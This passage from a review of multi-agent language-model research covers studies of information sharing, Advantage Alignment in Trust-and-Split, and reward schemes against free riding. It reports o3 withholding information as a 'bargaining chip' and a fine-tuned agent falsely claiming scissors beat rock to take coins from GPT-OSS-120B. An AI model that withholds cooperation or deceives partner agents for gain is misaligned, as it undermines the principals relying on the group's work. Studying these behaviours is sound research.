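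A simple program that requests every missing piece of information, answers every request and submits tasks immediately completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. To find out why language models did worse, the researchers automated either the requests or the replies. Automating requests was meant to test whether agents would share, while automating replies tested whether they could ask for the right information and submit their tasks. A third test paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared.

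| Model | Unassisted | Requests automated | Replies automated | Change in unassisted output with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% |
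| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +20% |

The middle three columns show output as a percentage of what the simple program achieved.

OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% of the possible tasks unassisted but 95% when replies were automatic, so it clearly understood how to do them. Yadav and colleagues also examined the reasoning that agents wrote down before acting. About 39% of o3's notes explicitly mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting its own tasks first, compared with none of the notes from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, an agent called a piece of information a "great bargaining chip". Written reasoning may not reveal what caused an action, but here it matches the behaviour.

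The evidence is weaker for o3-mini, which the researchers also classify as unwilling to share. Only 0.1% of its notes contained such language, and its response rate without assistance was 95%. Automating requests should help agents that are willing to share, yet o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17%. The agents still had to submit their own tasks in this test, and o3-mini submitted only 61% of those it could complete. It may have struggled with so many requests, so its low score doesn't measure unwillingness alone.

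"No direct gain" also leaves out how the other agents respond. An agent that shares only in exchange for something could benefit if its partners would otherwise ignore its requests, but not if they answer every request, because then it already gets everything it asks for. All the groups consisted of copies of a single model, so the experiments don't show how one bargaining agent would do among agents that share freely.

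The bonus gave every agent a positive reason to share. With it, o3 nearly tripled its output, from 34 tasks to 100, but that was still half of what was possible. Its response rate was 69%, so it was forgoing bonus payments by ignoring requests. The bonus is also larger than "10% of the value of a task" suggests, because each task needs four pieces. Payments could reach $4,000 for each $10,000 task, or more if agents also sent information that nobody needed.

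For some models, clearer instructions raised output more than a bonus did. Yadav and colleagues added three steps to the prompt, telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they can. This raised GPT-5-mini's output from 79 tasks to 157, compared with 137 for the bonus. With o3, the instructions raised output only to 63. A designer who saw only the low output might therefore choose payments when clearer instructions would raise it more.

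Yadav and colleagues found no clear relationship between general capability and output in this task, but eight models are too few to rule one out. All eight date from 2025, so the results may not apply to newer models.

### Cooperation that a defector can exploit

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) studies games in which agents can gain by being greedy. In one of them, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. The agents get different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and neither can see the other's. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. They exchange messages, then each proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the game scales them down in proportion.

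The pair does best when both agents are honest about their hands and give all the coins to the one that values them more. This produces 100 per round, or an average of 50 each. If both always demand everything, they get five coins each, worth an average of 27.5 per agent.

Piche and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters in three ways, using eight random seeds for each. Agents trained only on their own rewards became greedy, reporting their hands honestly but demanding all the coins. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards learned to cooperate almost perfectly. The third method, *Advantage Alignment*, trains agents to respond to how their partners treat them.

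Duque and colleagues originally developed Advantage Alignment for small neural networks. It changes how much credit agent 1 gets for its action in round $t$:

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

Here $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the two agents' advantages, or how much better than expected each did. Ordinary training uses only the first term. The sum in the second term is positive if agent 1 has been doing well recently, so agent 1 gets extra credit for actions that help its partner. If agent 1 has been doing badly, the sum is negative and it gets extra credit for actions that hurt its partner. The number $\beta$ controls the strength of this effect.

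For example, suppose the partner was greedy in the first round and agent 1's advantage was −2. In the second round, agent 1 takes an action that lowers the partner's advantage to −1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, agent 1 gets extra credit of 0.9 × (−1) × (0.9 × −2) = 1.62. Over many games, agents learn something similar to tit-for-tat. Training requires the partner's rewards, but the trained agent doesn't need to see them.

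The researchers then paired agents that had trained in different ways.

| Pair | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents trained on summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

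If one of the two summed-reward agents becomes greedy, it gains only 0.7 per round, but its partner loses 32.4. The appeal factor is therefore about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for free riding in the public goods game. The partner's owner can then raise the partner's reward from 17.5 to 27.5 by making it greedy too. High welfare in training can therefore disappear after two deviations, even though the first barely benefits the agent that makes it.

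The true gain against a summed-reward agent may be larger than 0.7, because the greedy agents hadn't trained to exploit this partner. But the rules limit the gain to about 5, since even an agent that took all ten coins in every round would average 55.

An agent that switches from Advantage Alignment to greed lowers its average reward from 41.6 to 30.0, so it has no incentive to switch. However, two Advantage Alignment agents together earn 83.2 per round, compared with 99.8 for two agents trained on summed rewards. Much of the difference comes from failed training runs, since two of the eight seeds produced greedy agents. If each agent in those two pairs earned 27.5, agents in the other six pairs averaged about 46.

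Piche and colleagues also trained new agents against frozen partners. When the partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate and found no way to earn more. When the partner was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the new agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and gave up the coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced similar exploitation after about 150 steps. Both GPT models used low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have exposed the false claims.

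Even an Advantage Alignment agent may be exploitable in the last of the ten rounds, as in the 100-round prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Playing greedily in that round against a fully cooperative partner would add at most 0.5 to the average reward per round, a gain that would be easy to miss.

The method also depends on details of the training. With $\beta = 0$, agents became greedy in all three games tested. In a bargaining game without messages, they also became greedy if they practised only against their latest versions instead of a mixture of old and new ones. With a different model, Olmo 3, all three Advantage Alignment runs broke down and the output became malformed.

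### Rewards that make contributing worthwhile

A designer can also change the rewards so that agents have no reason to free ride. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that work on a problem in sequence. Each model sees the previous model's output, or all the earlier outputs, and the last one gives the final answer. A model can save computation by leaving the work to the others.

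Let $c_i$ be the quality score of agent $i$'s output, $\ell_i$ its cost, $C$ the score of the final answer and $B$ the score needed for success. The reward for each of the $n$ agents is

$$R_i = -\ell_i + \kappa\,\frac{c_i^2}{B} + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P \cdot \mathbf{1}(C < B)$$

The second term is a bonus for the agent's own quality, the third gives it a share of the group's success, and the last fines everyone $P$ if the group fails. Liang and colleagues give conditions under which contributing is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The most important one is

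$$\rho > n \cdot \max_i \ell'_i(c_{\max})$$

Here $\ell'_i(c_{\max})$ is the cost of a little more quality when the agent is already doing its best work. The condition makes an agent's own share of any improvement worth more than the improvement costs. In the public goods game, it corresponds to a multiplier above 4. With a multiplier of 5, a player would get back 1.25 for every unit it contributed. The condition therefore removes the social dilemma rather than making cooperation possible within it. The theorem also sets minimum values for $\kappa$ and $P$, but in the proof this first condition alone makes maximum effort best for every agent.

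However, the proof uses a different reward from the one defined above. In the proof, agents receive a share of the sum of all contributions, while in the definition they receive a share of the final answer's score. If the last model ignores an earlier draft, improving that draft adds to the sum but not to the final score. The bonus differs too, because in the proof it depends on the previous agent's quality as well as the agent's own. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that contributing is an equilibrium under the reward that Liang and colleagues define.

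Another problem is that the paper's numerical example can't satisfy the conditions in the proof. Three agents can each contribute between 0 and 1, and the computed equilibrium has contributions of 0.267, 1 and 1, but under those conditions all three would contribute 1. The first agent does contribute something, but the theorem also assumes that every model's output has a positive minimum quality, so an agent can "contribute" in this sense while doing as little as possible.

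The practical results are more encouraging. Liang and colleagues combined three small models: SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with 8 billion each. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| What each model sees | MMLU without the scheme | MMLU with it | GSM8K without the scheme | GSM8K with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
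| The previous output | 72% | 78% | 79% | 93% |
| All earlier outputs | 71% | 72% | 77% | 96% |

The order of the models also affected accuracy on MMLU, which was between 44% and 56% when SmolLM2 came last and between 69% and 78% for the other orders. A weak final model can lower accuracy even if every agent has the right incentives.

The main experiments measured accuracy and the number of tokens used. None tested a deviation, so the results don't show whether an agent could earn more by doing less. The training also covered only a narrow set of policies. Each agent learned to choose settings that guide how its language model generates text, but an owner could go beyond those policies by rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model.

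A direct test would freeze two of the three models and retrain the third to maximise its own reward, including its computing costs. No study from 2026 seems to train a deviating language model against a fixed team of several others, although one may exist under another name. Experiments by Wang, Politi and colleagues and by Piche and colleagues come closest, but they involve only two players. In a larger team, partners may also be unable to tell which agent withheld effort.
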